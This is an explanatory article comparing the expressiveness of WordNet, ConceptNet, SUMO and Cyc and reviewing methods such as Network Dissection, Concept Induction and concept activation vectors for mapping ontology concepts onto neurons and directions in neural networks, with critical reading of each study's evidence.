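# Linking Ontology Concepts from WordNet, ConceptNet, SUMO and Cyc to Neural Network Activations

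## The four ontologies, network activations, and what it means to link them

In computer science, an ontology is a vocabulary of concepts and relations together with axioms, which are statements that count as true within it, such as "every dog is a mammal." People write ontologies by hand, in symbols, so that a program can look up what they contain or deduce what follows. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit the data. Whatever the network learns about dogs is stored in unlabeled patterns of numbers.

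Linking an ontology to a network means finding something inside the network that corresponds to a symbol such as Dog, then testing whether the correspondence respects the ontology's axioms. One reason to do this is to check how a model organizes its concepts. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) give the example of an image model that distinguishes frogs, cats, dogs and horses. The model may group them by biology, with the three mammals separate from the frog, or by the backgrounds they usually have in photographs. Comparing the model with an ontology can reveal which grouping it uses, even when its accuracy does not.

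WordNet, ConceptNet, SUMO and Cyc all cover dogs, but they differ greatly in what their languages can express. Three everyday facts illustrate the difference: dogs are mammals, mammals are animals, and every dog has a nose. The first two are is-a relations, which link a narrower concept to a broader one. The third combines "every" with "there is a", which two of the four ontologies cannot express.

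### WordNet and ConceptNet

The psychologist George A. Miller started WordNet at Princeton University in the 1980s to arrange English words by meaning instead of spelling, and the linguist Christiane Fellbaum later extended it. Version 3.0 came out in 2006. Princeton has made only one release since, in 2011, and according to McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond it covered fewer words than version 3.0. WordNet has hardly grown in twenty years, from 117,659 synsets in version 3.0, according to its statistics page *wnstats*, to 120,564 now in a community successor, Open English Wordnet.

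A synset is a set of words that share one sense. The synset for the animal contains "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris", and World of Taxonomy's *dog.n.01* shows its link to a broader synset, canine. The broader synset is called the hypernym and the narrower one the hyponym. From canine the links continue through carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal, so a program gets the first two facts of the example by following them upward. "Dog" is also a word for a cad, a frankfurter and an andiron, each with its own synset. About one in six words in WordNet 3.0 has more than one sense. A network's input is words, so anyone who wants to find WordNet's synset for the animal inside the network has to exclude the other senses of "dog".

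Besides hypernym links, WordNet has links for opposites and parts, as described in *Open English WordNet (2022 version)* (McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues, 2022). It has no variables, no "and" or "not", and no quantifiers ("every" and "some"). By convention, readers take a hypernym link to mean "every X is a Y", which works well. Part links have no such convention. The only part WordNet gives for the dog is "flag", a conspicuously marked tail. If an editor added a part link from nose to dog, it could mean that every dog has a nose, that some dogs do, or that every nose belongs to a dog, and the notation wouldn't specify which.

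ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999 to collect everyday facts from volunteers over the web. Version 5.8 also draws on Wiktionary, WordNets in many languages and a 2012 release of Cyc's free subset, according to ConceptNet's entry for *nose*. Its developers counted about 21 million links among 8 million terms in version 5.5, from 2017. Each link is a weighted triple, made up of two terms, a relation from a short list (IsA, HasA, UsedFor and some thirty others) and a number for the link's strength.

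ConceptNet's terms are mostly words and phrases, so different senses of a word share one entry. The entry for *dog* lists a dog as a type of mammal, a type of chap and a type of artwork, the last presumably because of Goya's painting *The Dog*. The entry for *nose* lists a dog among the things that have a nose, alongside a cat, an elephant and a face, but the triple (dog, HasA, nose) does not state that every dog has one. Its weight does not either, because a well-supported link can still have exceptions. ConceptNet also attaches the phrase "found on all mammals" to *nose*, but the quantifier is only text inside a label. Similarly, a nose has "two nostrils", "2 nostrils" and "two holes called nostrils", which are three separate terms that a program cannot connect unless it can interpret English.

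### SUMO and Cyc

SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, dates from 2001, when its creators merged the general-purpose formal theories they could find in open academic work. The engineering association IEEE owns it, and Adam Pease, one of those creators, still edits it. Its basic unit is the logical axiom, written in SUO-KIF, a language that puts the operator first and marks variables with a question mark. SUMO represents nostrils quite differently, giving their number in a form that a theorem prover can use. An axiom under *Nose* reads, in English: if something is a nose, then there exist two nostrils, not equal to each other, both connected to it.

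The same pattern yields the third fact of the example. SUMO has an axiom by which every vertebrate has a spinal column, and with the terms changed it becomes:

```
(=> (instance ?D DomesticDog)
    (exists (?N)
        (and (instance ?N Nose) (part ?N ?D))))
```

For every dog, there is a nose that is part of it. SUO-KIF also allows a formula to appear where a name normally would. For example, SUMO's axiom on sneezing gives the purpose of a sneeze as an embedded statement that something that was just in the nasal cavity is removed from it. Logicians classify this as higher-order logic, which goes beyond first-order logic, where variables range only over things.

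Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas to write down common sense, and from 1995 he developed it at his company, Cycorp. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (2006) reports more than 2.2 million assertions about 250,000 terms, after some 900 person-years of work. The free subset, OpenCyc, had 47,000 terms in 2006. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reports tens of millions of rules, a figure that outsiders can hardly check. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc may have had little influence on AI research because it is closed.

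Cyc's language, CycL, writes is-a as `genls`. Matuszek and colleagues define it with the axiom that every instance of a type is also an instance of any type above it. SUMO defines `subclass` in the same way, whereas WordNet leaves the meaning of is-a to the reader. CycL also has shorthand for common patterns. For instance, a file of Cyc-style assertions hosted by SWI-Prolog uses the predicate `relationAllExists` to record that every backhoe has a clutch. The same predicate could record that every dog has a nose.

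| | Dogs are mammals | Mammals are animals | Every dog has a nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | dog → canine → carnivore → placental → mammal | mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal | cannot be written |
| ConceptNet | (dog, IsA, mammal) | (mammal, IsA, animal) | (dog, HasA, nose), without the "every" |
| SUMO | `(subclass DomesticDog Mammal)` | `(subclass Mammal Animal)` | the axiom above |
| Cyc | `(genls Dog Mammal)` | `(genls Mammal Animal)` | `(relationAllExists properPhysicalParts Dog Nose)` |

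A dog may lose its nose to surgery, so "every dog has a nose" is not strictly true. In a 2006 passage quoted in inariksit's notes on CycL, Cyc's developers distinguish "All dogs are mammals", which is true by definition, from "Dogs have four legs", which has exceptions. CycL marks the second kind as true by default, and Cycorp's *Glossary* explains that such an assertion stands unless there is evidence against it. According to the glossary, every assertion also belongs to exactly one "microtheory", a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. CycL can also distinguish a fact about dogs from a fact about the symbol `Dog`, such as who created it and when.

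Most symbolic systems are much less expressive than this. Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that deduction in an expressive logic tends to be slow, so builders settle for a faster, simpler representation, such as a graph of triples. They claim that Cyc avoids this trade-off and reasons in higher-order logic in real time.

In 1998, Nicola Guarino defined an ontology as a vocabulary for describing some reality, plus explicit assumptions about the intended meaning of its words. Keser and colleagues write this as a pair (V, A). The vocabulary V contains concepts, which are predicates of one thing ("x is a dog"), and relations, which are predicates of two ("x is part of y"). The assumptions A form a theory in first-order or higher-order logic. By this definition, WordNet and ConceptNet are nearly all vocabulary, while SUMO and Cyc also include a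 substantial set of assumptions.

Rules make up a small share of SUMO's axioms. SUMO's *Knowledge base statistics* (2026) lists 15,796 terms and 219,033 axioms as of 9 June 2026. Over 211,000 of the axioms are plain facts without variables, such as that a nose is a kind of organ, and many of these only attach words to terms. There are 7,613 rules, of which 2,030 are higher-order. A method that carried over all the plain facts and nothing else would therefore cover more than nine tenths of the axioms but miss the rules, from which most of the interesting deductions come.

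### What activations are

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the new list to the next layer. Each number in the new list is the output of one unit, or neuron. The whole list is the layer's activation vector for that input. It can be pictured as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per neuron, often several thousand in total. Activations change with every input, even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

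Most language models today are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that each layer adds its results to this vector rather than replacing it. The additions come from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each position by itself. There is therefore no single "activation for dog". The word has one vector in layer 3 and another in layer 20, and both change with the sentence around it. Anyone who reports finding a concept in a network has to name the layer and the inputs.

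The model turns its final activation into a prediction by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Each token has an unembedding vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so for a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to output it.

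The dot product grows with the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity removes length and keeps only direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both vectors in the example have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling b doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for ones that point in opposite directions.

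A cosine of 0.2 is small in the plane, but it can be a strong signal in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 1/64. Such a space has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, while WordNet has about 120,000 synsets. If a network gives directions to that many concepts, most of them have to overlap a little. Barez and colleagues describe this as the superposition hypothesis and stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

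### Grounding: a map and a rule of truth

From here on, grounding means providing a map and a rule. The map links an ontology's symbols to parts of a network's activations, such as neurons, directions or regions. The rule determines when a symbolic statement counts as true of those parts. Without the rule, the map only labels the parts, but papers tend to specify the rule less explicitly than the map.

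Keser and colleagues supply both the map and the membership rule. The map sends each concept C to a concept vector e(C). An input with activation v falls under C when the distance between v and e(C), cosine or some other, is close to zero. In practice, someone has to choose how close is close enough. They keep the logical definition of is-a, so mammal is a superclass of dog if every v that falls under dog also falls under mammal. A high cosine between the two concept vectors can't replace this definition, because cosine is symmetric and a rule that made all dogs mammals would also make all mammals dogs.

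In SUMO, the variable in "every v" ranges over things in the world, such as dogs, but in a network it ranges over activations. The sentence "there is no dog in this house" may well produce a strong dog activation. A grounding can therefore directly test only statements about how the network represents its inputs. It is harder to find a rule for deciding whether statements with negation, quantifiers or nested formulas are true, and for some of them geometric representations have formal limits.

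The word "grounding" has an older use in Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, which is the question of how symbols in a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, given that a dictionary explains words only with other words. Tying SUMO's `DomesticDog` to a direction in a language model connects one internal item to another and leaves open whether either refers to dogs, so it does not solve Harnad's problem. Grounding an ontology in a network's activations also differs from training vectors on a knowledge base. Researchers have long fitted word vectors to WordNet's links or made new vectors for ConceptNet's triples. These vectors reflect the ontology because researchers trained them to, so they are not evidence of what a network learned from text or images on its own.

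*Decoupling Formal and Natural Language Token Embeddings in Fine-Tuned Models* (Thompson and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distinction between a word and an ontology's term matters. Thompson and colleagues trained language models to translate English into SUO-KIF, once with SUMO's own terms and once with every term replaced by five random capital letters. On a standard set of 100 sentences, the model Flan-T5 produced correct syntax and only genuine SUMO terms 8% of the time with the real names and 70% with the random ones. What the model had already learned about the English words interfered with its use of the formal terms that resemble them. Taking the vector of the word "historian" as the vector of SUMO's `Historian` is therefore an assumption that needs testing.

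### Three tests

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. Any proposed grounding can therefore be tested for prediction and for causal relevance. An ontology adds a third test, which concerns the relations between its concepts.

Researchers first test whether the concept can be read from the activations. They collect inputs with and without dogs, record the activations, and check whether the proposed neuron or direction distinguishes the two groups on inputs that weren't used to choose it. For a direction, they usually measure the projection, which is the dot product of the activation with a concept vector of length 1. If they don't already have a vector, they often train a probe, a small classifier that learns one from labelled activations. Raw accuracy can overstate how well a detector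 works. For example, if one input in a hundred shows a dog, a detector that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time. A good probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

Concepts can each pass the reading test and still fail together as an ontology. Suppose a dog detector fires on 1,000 inputs and the mammal detector fires on only 950 of them. Both detectors may be excellent by ordinary standards, but "every dog is a mammal" has 50 counterexamples, and a reasoner that took both detectors' outputs as true would derive contradictions. The second test is therefore whether the mapping preserves relations between concepts: whether is-a links hold in the right direction, whether sibling concepts stay distinct, and whether concepts group as they do in the ontology rather than by photographic background. How strict to be is a choice. A logician will want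 no counterexamples, while most experiments require only an average better than chance.

In the causal test, an experimenter changes the activations and observes how the output changes. The experimenter either adds a multiple of the concept vector to the activation or removes the part of the activation that lies along it, then runs the rest of the network. If the vector represents "dog", adding it should make a language model more likely to talk about dogs without affecting unrelated topics. The is-a relation gives a more specific prediction: adding "dog" should also add "mammal" and "animal", but removing "dog" should not remove "mammal", because the animal might be a cat. Success on this test is the strongest evidence of the three, but it doesn't show that the vector is the model's only representation of the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model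 toward or away from refusing requests. The model may also represent refusal elsewhere, and the direction may not fully explain how it does so.

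## A concept as a neuron: labelling single units from an ontology

The simplest grounding links each concept to one neuron and counts the concept as present when that neuron's output is high. Researchers only have to find out what each neuron responds to, without choosing a direction or training a probe. At first they did this by hand, looking at the images that activated a neuron most and guessing what they had in common.

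### Network Dissection

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues automated the guessing with a method called Network Dissection, which they applied to convolutional networks. These image models pass the same small filters over every part of a picture, and each filter is a "unit". A filter's output for an image is a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds in each place. Network Dissection compares these grids with Broden, a collection of images with labels on individual pixels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colors.

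For each unit, the method finds the threshold that the unit exceeds in only 0.5% of all locations. It then enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points, and counts the unit as "on" wherever the enlarged grid exceeds the threshold. Finally, it compares these places with the pixels that carry a given label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

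IoU = pixels that are on and labelled "dog" / pixels that are on, labelled "dog", or both

Both counts cover the whole collection. The score is 1 if the unit is on at exactly the dog pixels and 0 if it is on at none of them.

Suppose a unit is active at 100 pixels, 50 on dogs and 50 on cats, and the collection contains 100 pixels of each animal. The label "dog" has an intersection of 50 and a union of 150, so it scores 0.33, as does "cat". "Animal" would be a better label, but Network Dissection can assign it only if annotators also marked those pixels "animal". The method scores each label separately against its own set of pixels and doesn't use the fact that dogs are animals. Massidda and Bacciu try to remove this limitation in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

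### WordNet concepts for units and circuits

Massidda and Bacciu matched Broden's object labels to WordNet synsets, followed the is-a links upward, and gave each broader concept all the pixels of the concepts below it. In the example, "animal" now has 200 pixels, the unit covers 100 of them, and "animal" scores 0.5, higher than either "dog" or "cat". This raised the number of object concepts available as labels from 672 to 1,177. In AlexNet, one of the networks they studied, more than half of the concepts that passed the IoU threshold were these broader ones.

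However, the is-a links come from the labels used for scoring, which count every dog pixel as an animal pixel regardless of what the network does. A good score for "animal" therefore shows that a unit responds to animals, but it is not evidence that the network itself relates dogs to animals.

IoU also works badly for a unit that responds to several things, because every pixel where the unit is on outside a concept lowers its score for that concept. Massidda and Bacciu write that most units respond to several things. They propose a more lenient score called recall, which is the share of a concept's pixels at which the unit is on. A unit that covered most buses and most flowers would score well for both. However, recall ignores false alarms, which are limited only by the general cap of 0.5% on the locations where a unit is on. It also favors narrow concepts. When a broad concept is made up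 of separate narrower ones, its recall is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of the narrower concepts scores as high or higher.

Unit 196 in the last block of ResNet-18 shows how far the two scores can differ. Its best labels by IoU are house (0.098), shelter (0.035) and building (0.031). Its best labels by recall are bandstand (0.631), pavilion (0.568) and shed (0.469). Both sets of labels suggest that the unit responds to roofed structures, and it is on at 63% of bandstand pixels but only 0.5% of locations overall. However, its best IoU is below 0.1, so it is far from being a house detector.

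The three networks in the study, AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet, were trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Massidda and Bacciu used WordNet a second time to group the networks' units. They connected two units when one came before the other in the network and their concepts were similar by a WordNet-based measure, and they called each connected group a circuit. One circuit in AlexNet had 27 units with six labels: clothing, garment, trouser, sweater, shirt and jersey.

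Massidda and Bacciu then switched the circuit off and measured top-5 accuracy for each kind of scene, which is the share of images for which the right answer is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. Accuracy fell by 8 percentage points for clothing stores, 6 for gift shops, 5 for dressing rooms and 3 each for fabric stores and closets. It hardly changed for most other scenes. This is a causal test, and the damage was mostly to the scenes one would expect from the labels. As a control, they switched off only the units labelled "jersey", which lowered accuracy by 5 points each for clothing stores and gift shops and also affected hardware stores and castles. The control removes fewer units, so some of the difference in damage is expected. Removing 27 randomly chosen units would be a fairer comparison.

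The same framework can label weighted combinations of units. For each concept and layer, Massidda and Bacciu trained a classifier to reproduce the concept's pixels from all the units, and these combinations matched their concepts better than single units did. In ResNet-18, they found a circuit of 16 combinations for six animal concepts and measured whether strengthening one combination strengthened those in a later layer. The influence between these related concepts was consistently positive, for example from "vertebrate" to "placental", and averaged zero when they shuffled the concepts. However, it does not show which of two concepts is broader.

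### ConceptNet labels for word vectors

In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues used ConceptNet to label the coordinates of word vectors, because words have no pixels to annotate. They started from GloVe vectors, which have 300 coordinates and were computed from 6 billion words of text, and rewrote each one as a sum of a few items from a list of 1,000 basis vectors. Each word then has 1,000 coordinates, most of them zero. With the standard way of learning the list, about 53 are nonzero on average. Sparse autoencoders later applied much the same idea to the activations of language models.

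To label a coordinate, Balogh and colleagues collected the words for which it is nonzero and looked for a concept that ConceptNet links to unusually many of them. Their measure compares how often the concept c and the coordinate b occur together with how often they would by chance:

NPPMI(c, b) = max(0, ln[P(c, b) / (P(c) P(b))] / −ln P(c, b))

P(c) is the share of words with a link to the concept, P(b) the share with a nonzero value at the coordinate, and P(c, b) the share with both. If P(c) and P(b) are each 1% and P(c, b) is 0.5%, the link and the nonzero value occur together 50 times as often as expected by chance, and the measure is ln 50 / −ln 0.005 = 0.74. The concept with the highest value becomes the label, together with any near-synonyms. Because the calculation uses only whether a link exists, "lemon" counts toward "sour" just as it would toward "fruit", and the label does not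 show whether the words are kinds of the concept, have it as a property or are connected to it in some other way.

Some of the labels are convincing. One coordinate is labelled "farm, farmer", and its top words include maize, wheat, soybean and livestock. Coordinates can also separate senses that share one entry in ConceptNet. For example, "virus" is prominent in one coordinate labelled "computer, network, desktop" and in another labelled "disease, pathology". Others are wrong. A coordinate whose top words are porgy, tchaikovsky, bluebeard, falstaff and ariadne is labelled "Greek mythology", but Balogh and colleagues note that its theme is opera. Another coordinate with the same label has the top words juno, award, gemini, jupiter and emmy. They defend this label because Juno is the Roman counterpart of Hera, but Juno, Gemini and Emmy are also the names of entertainment awards, which explains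 the list better.

Balogh and colleagues do not count how many labels are sound, so the share can only be judged indirectly. In 66% to 73% of coordinates, depending on how they built the basis, the ten top words were closer together in ConceptNet than ten random words with a value of zero. That is an upper-end estimate of how many coordinates have a coherent theme, and even those can get the wrong label. A stricter score, from 0 to 1, combines whether a coordinate's 50 top words have a link to its label with whether words held back during labelling turn up at the right coordinate. It was between 0.07 and 0.12. Gaps in ConceptNet lower this score too, since a word can fit a label without having a link to it. Even so, the result gives little reason to rely on the labels to look up what each coordinate means.

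### Concept Induction

Pixel labels are expensive, and counting shared links shows only a loose association. A group at Kansas State University has tried a method based on deductive reasoning, which needs only a list of the objects in each image. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues) gives the fullest account.

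The researchers trained a network, ResNet50V2, to sort images from the ADE20K dataset into ten kinds of scene, including bathroom, highway and skyscraper. A layer near the network's output has 64 neurons, each of which produces one number per image. The researchers ran 1,370 images through the network and recorded each neuron's maximum output. For each neuron, they used images that reached at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples and images at or below 20% as negative examples. Neuron 1 had a maximum of 10.90, so its positive examples scored 8.72 or more and its negative examples 2.18 or less.

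A program called ECII then searched for a description-logic expression that is true of the positive examples and not of the negative ones. Its ontology has about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, connected only by is-a links. An image enters the ontology through its list of objects: if annotators recorded a door, the program connects the image to the class with exactly that name. Given the ontology K, the positive examples P and the negative examples N, an ideal expression E satisfies

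K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N

where ⊨ means that the statement follows logically from the ontology. Usually no expression separates the two groups perfectly, so ECII ranks candidates by coverage:

coverage(E) = (positives that E includes + negatives that E excludes) / all examples

The winning label for neuron 1 was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. Some neurons were labelled with two classes joined by "and", such as "mountain and bushes" for neuron 16. Because the ontology is only a hierarchy, the search does not use relations such as "has part", and the labels are just one or two class names.

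High coverage is weak evidence here that a label is right, because the negative examples far outnumber the positive ones and an expression true of no image would also score high. Every label in the study had a coverage above 0.96, including "fire hydrant" for neuron 20, but that neuron later responded to 6% of new fire hydrant pictures and 13% of other pictures.

The researchers therefore tested each label on new images, downloading up to 200 from Google Images. They used four fifths of these to confirm the label, which required at least 80% to activate the neuron. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 pictures did (89%), compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels. They used the remaining 47 crosswalk pictures in a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether pictures with the label rank higher by activation than chance would explain. The average activation was 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for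 other pictures, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

Fourteen of the 64 neurons never responded to any image. Twenty of the other 50 had their labels confirmed, and 19 of those passed the statistical test. The exception was neuron 0, labelled "building", which responded to 81% of building pictures and 73% of other pictures. The method found a statistically supported label for 30% of the layer's neurons, or 38% of those that responded to at least one image.

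These figures depend heavily on what counts as "activating" a neuron. According to the 2023 paper by Dalal and colleagues, a picture had to reach 80% of the neuron's maximum. That can't be right for neuron 1, because if 43 of 47 pictures had reached that threshold of 8.72, the average would be at least 7.98 instead of 4.17. A later table by Dalal and colleagues gives rates for any activation above zero, and for many labels they are identical to the rates in the confirmation test. A label therefore seems to count as confirmed when 80% of the pictures produce any activation above zero.

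This is a weak requirement. Neuron 43 has the confirmed label "central reservation" (the strip between the two directions of a highway) because it is active for 96% of pictures showing one, but it is also active for 85% of other pictures. If only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum are counted, the 85% falls to 20%. The table does not report how many central reservations the neuron would miss at that cutoff.

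The choice of comparison pictures also favors the labels. Most of these pictures come from searches for the study's other labels, many of which name things found in kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms. A neuron that responded to any street could easily be mistaken for a crosswalk neuron if the comparison pictures showed saucepans and night tables. Neuron 1 responded to some pictures of roads, cars and fire hydrants but not to several computer-generated crosswalks, so "street seen from ground level" might describe it just as well as "crosswalk".

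In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues tested labels from two other sources with the same procedure. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that connects images and text to choose among 20,000 common English words, produced confirmed labels for 8 neurons. The language model GPT-4, working from the lists of objects in the positive and negative images, produced them for 27, compared with 20 for Concept Induction. But GPT-4's labels often named whole scenes, such as "Bathroom" or "Street Scene", and only 14 were distinct, compared with 19 from Concept Induction. The ontology gives finer labels but also stranger ones, such as "lid and soap dispenser" for neuron 29. In a related experiment, people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than ECII's. An ontology is therefore hardly necessary for someone who only wants a readable label. Its advantages are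 that the label has a defined place in a hierarchy and that anyone can retrace the search.

So far the tests have made little use of a label's place in the hierarchy. If every skyscraper is a building, pictures that activate a skyscraper neuron should also activate the building neuron. The procedure checks one label at a time, so it would not detect cases where this fails.

### The case studies of 2026

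Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network (InceptionV3) and image collection (SUN2012). They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 passed the statistical test, a clear improvement on the earlier 19. However, the replication comes from the same group and uses the same lenient rule, under which the confirmed neurons also responded to between 23% and 79% of pictures for other labels. Six of the 32 share the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognize. A neuron near the output may therefore be tracking a scene from the training task, which is little evidence of the concepts the network formed by itself.

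Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) extend this work in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, going deeper into the network and using more of description logic. They studied three depths of four kinds of convolutional network trained on photographs of crops, weeds and flowers, using small patches that mostly show background. Their ontology describes each patch by measurements of texture, edges and similar properties, sorted into intervals. A typical expression has the form "an image that has a feature in this range", which uses a role and the quantifier "there is a". The range might be 0.105 to 0.150 on a texture filter, so the label is precise but hardly a concept in the everyday sense.

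This study also has stricter rules. The researchers derived each expression from 70% of the images and tested it on the rest. They required both statistical significance and a minimum effect size, a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random patch fitting the description activates the neuron more than a random patch that doesn't fit, minus the chance of the reverse. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a feature description, about 22,300 showed a significant difference, and 13,164 (27.4%) met both conditions, so the size requirement removed about 40% of the significant results. The earlier studies had no such requirement, which may have let weak labels through. In the ADE20K study, for example, neuron 18 passed as "slope" with an average activation of 1.59 for slopes and 1.37 for everything else.

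The success rate was highest in the middle layers, averaging 40%, and fell to 12% in the deepest layers. Such simple visual properties probably suit middle layers better because deep layers combine them into something more complex. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers tested the two most successful groups, edge measurements and one family of texture filters, only in middle layers. Dalal and colleagues state that the associations they found do not establish which features influence the network's decisions.

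The same reservation applies to every label that Concept Induction has confirmed, because the tests record which pictures a neuron responds to but never change its activation. A crosswalk neuron might raise the network's score for "street", lower its score for "bathroom", or have almost no effect because later weights cancel it out. Switching the neuron off, as Massidda and Bacciu did with their clothing circuit, would help distinguish these cases.

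### Several meanings per unit, several units per concept

Even perfect tests would not help if networks do not store one concept per neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Dalal and colleagues mention 2020 work by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, who extended Network Dissection to combinations of labels with "and", "or" and "not", and found some neurons with an abstract meaning and others that were polysemantic. "Bus or flower" may describe such a neuron accurately, but WordNet has no synset for it. Following the is-a links upward from both words leads to something like "physical object", which is far too broad. Massidda and Bacciu's recall score assigns these neurons several labels. This is more accurate than a single label, but the grounding is lost because a high output no longer indicates which of the concepts is present.

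Concepts also spread over several neurons. In the ADE20K network, four neurons had "skyscraper" in their label or among the alternatives. Dalal and colleagues consider this natural and expect individual neurons to react to various stimuli, while groups of neurons active at the same time carry the specific information. The 64 neurons form 2^64 groups, which is too many to test, so they tested only groups whose labels are related in meaning.

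Grouping neurons works well for skyscrapers. Neuron 22 alone is active for 99% of skyscraper pictures but also for 55% of others. All four neurons in the group are active together for 81% of skyscraper pictures and only 13% of others, so the group misses more skyscrapers but removes most of the false alarms. The improvement is smaller for "pillow", where a pair of neurons still responds to 46% of other pictures, compared with 61% for the better of the two alone.

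Dalal and colleagues derive what they call error margins from such figures. For example, neuron 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum for 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and they conclude that when it does so, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This confuses the share of pictures without a buffet that trigger a detection with the share of detections that are wrong. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet and the neuron detects it every time, then 100 pictures yield one correct detection and about 12 false ones, so a detection is wrong more than 90% of the time. The margins also vary with the source of the images. For neuron 1 at 40% of its maximum, the false alarm rate was 1.5% on pictures from Google and 9.8% on images from ADE20K, where people recruited online had checked which objects were present.

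The most telling evidence against matching concepts to single neurons comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which Dalal and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 69 concepts on the activations of the whole layer. The linear classifiers, which amount to concept activation vectors, were right for 92% of new images on average. Neuron 60, labelled "paper towels and jar", responded to none of the 87 pictures retrieved for it, but the classifiers recognized paper towels with 92% accuracy and jars with 97%. The layer has only 50 working neurons, too few for each of the 69 concepts to have its own.

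## A concept as a direction: cosine similarity as the test of membership

A linear classifier gives every neuron in a layer a weight, and these weights form a vector in the layer's activation space. Labelling one neuron "dog" is the special case in which that neuron has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0. Mapping concepts to directions therefore covers single neurons and all their weighted combinations.

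Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much combining filters helps. They used the image network AlexNet and Broden, the image collection from Network Dissection. For each of 682 concepts, they learned how to weight a layer's filters so that the weighted sum would pick out the concept's pixels. On average this worked better than the best single filter, and for some colors it worked up to four times as well. Not all of a layer's filters were needed. In the last convolutional layer, performance peaked at about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors.

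### Three ways to find the direction

The simplest way is to average. A researcher runs the network on inputs that contain the concept and on inputs that do not, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

w = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

If the two averages are (5, 2) and (5, −1), the concept vector is (0, 3), because the 5 common to all inputs cancels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this "difference in means" with other methods on two Gemma-2 language models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested and only 144 training texts per concept. Some test texts were designed to mislead the methods by using a related word in a different sense. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts and outperformed sparse autoencoders.

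Success on short texts can have a trivial explanation, though, because a "concept" in a passage of a few sentences may be little more than the presence of certain words. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a probe for "ambition" in Llama-3-8B that worked on the average of the tokens' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them. It also reports an experiment on longer texts, where this average was no longer enough.

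The second way is to train a classifier. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures, then train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV). To test whether the network uses the concept, they calculate for each picture of a zebra whether a tiny step along the "striped" vector would raise the network's score for "zebra", and they report the share of pictures for which it would.

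A classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even two random ones, so a CAV may mean nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept if its effect on the output is inconsistent.

The third way needs no examples. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them together so that a picture would have a high cosine with its own caption and a low one with other pictures' captions. The text network's output for "a photo of a dog" can then serve as the concept vector for dogs. This is convenient for an ontology because most of its concepts have a name but no pictures. The drawback is that "crane" gets a single vector for both the bird and the machine.

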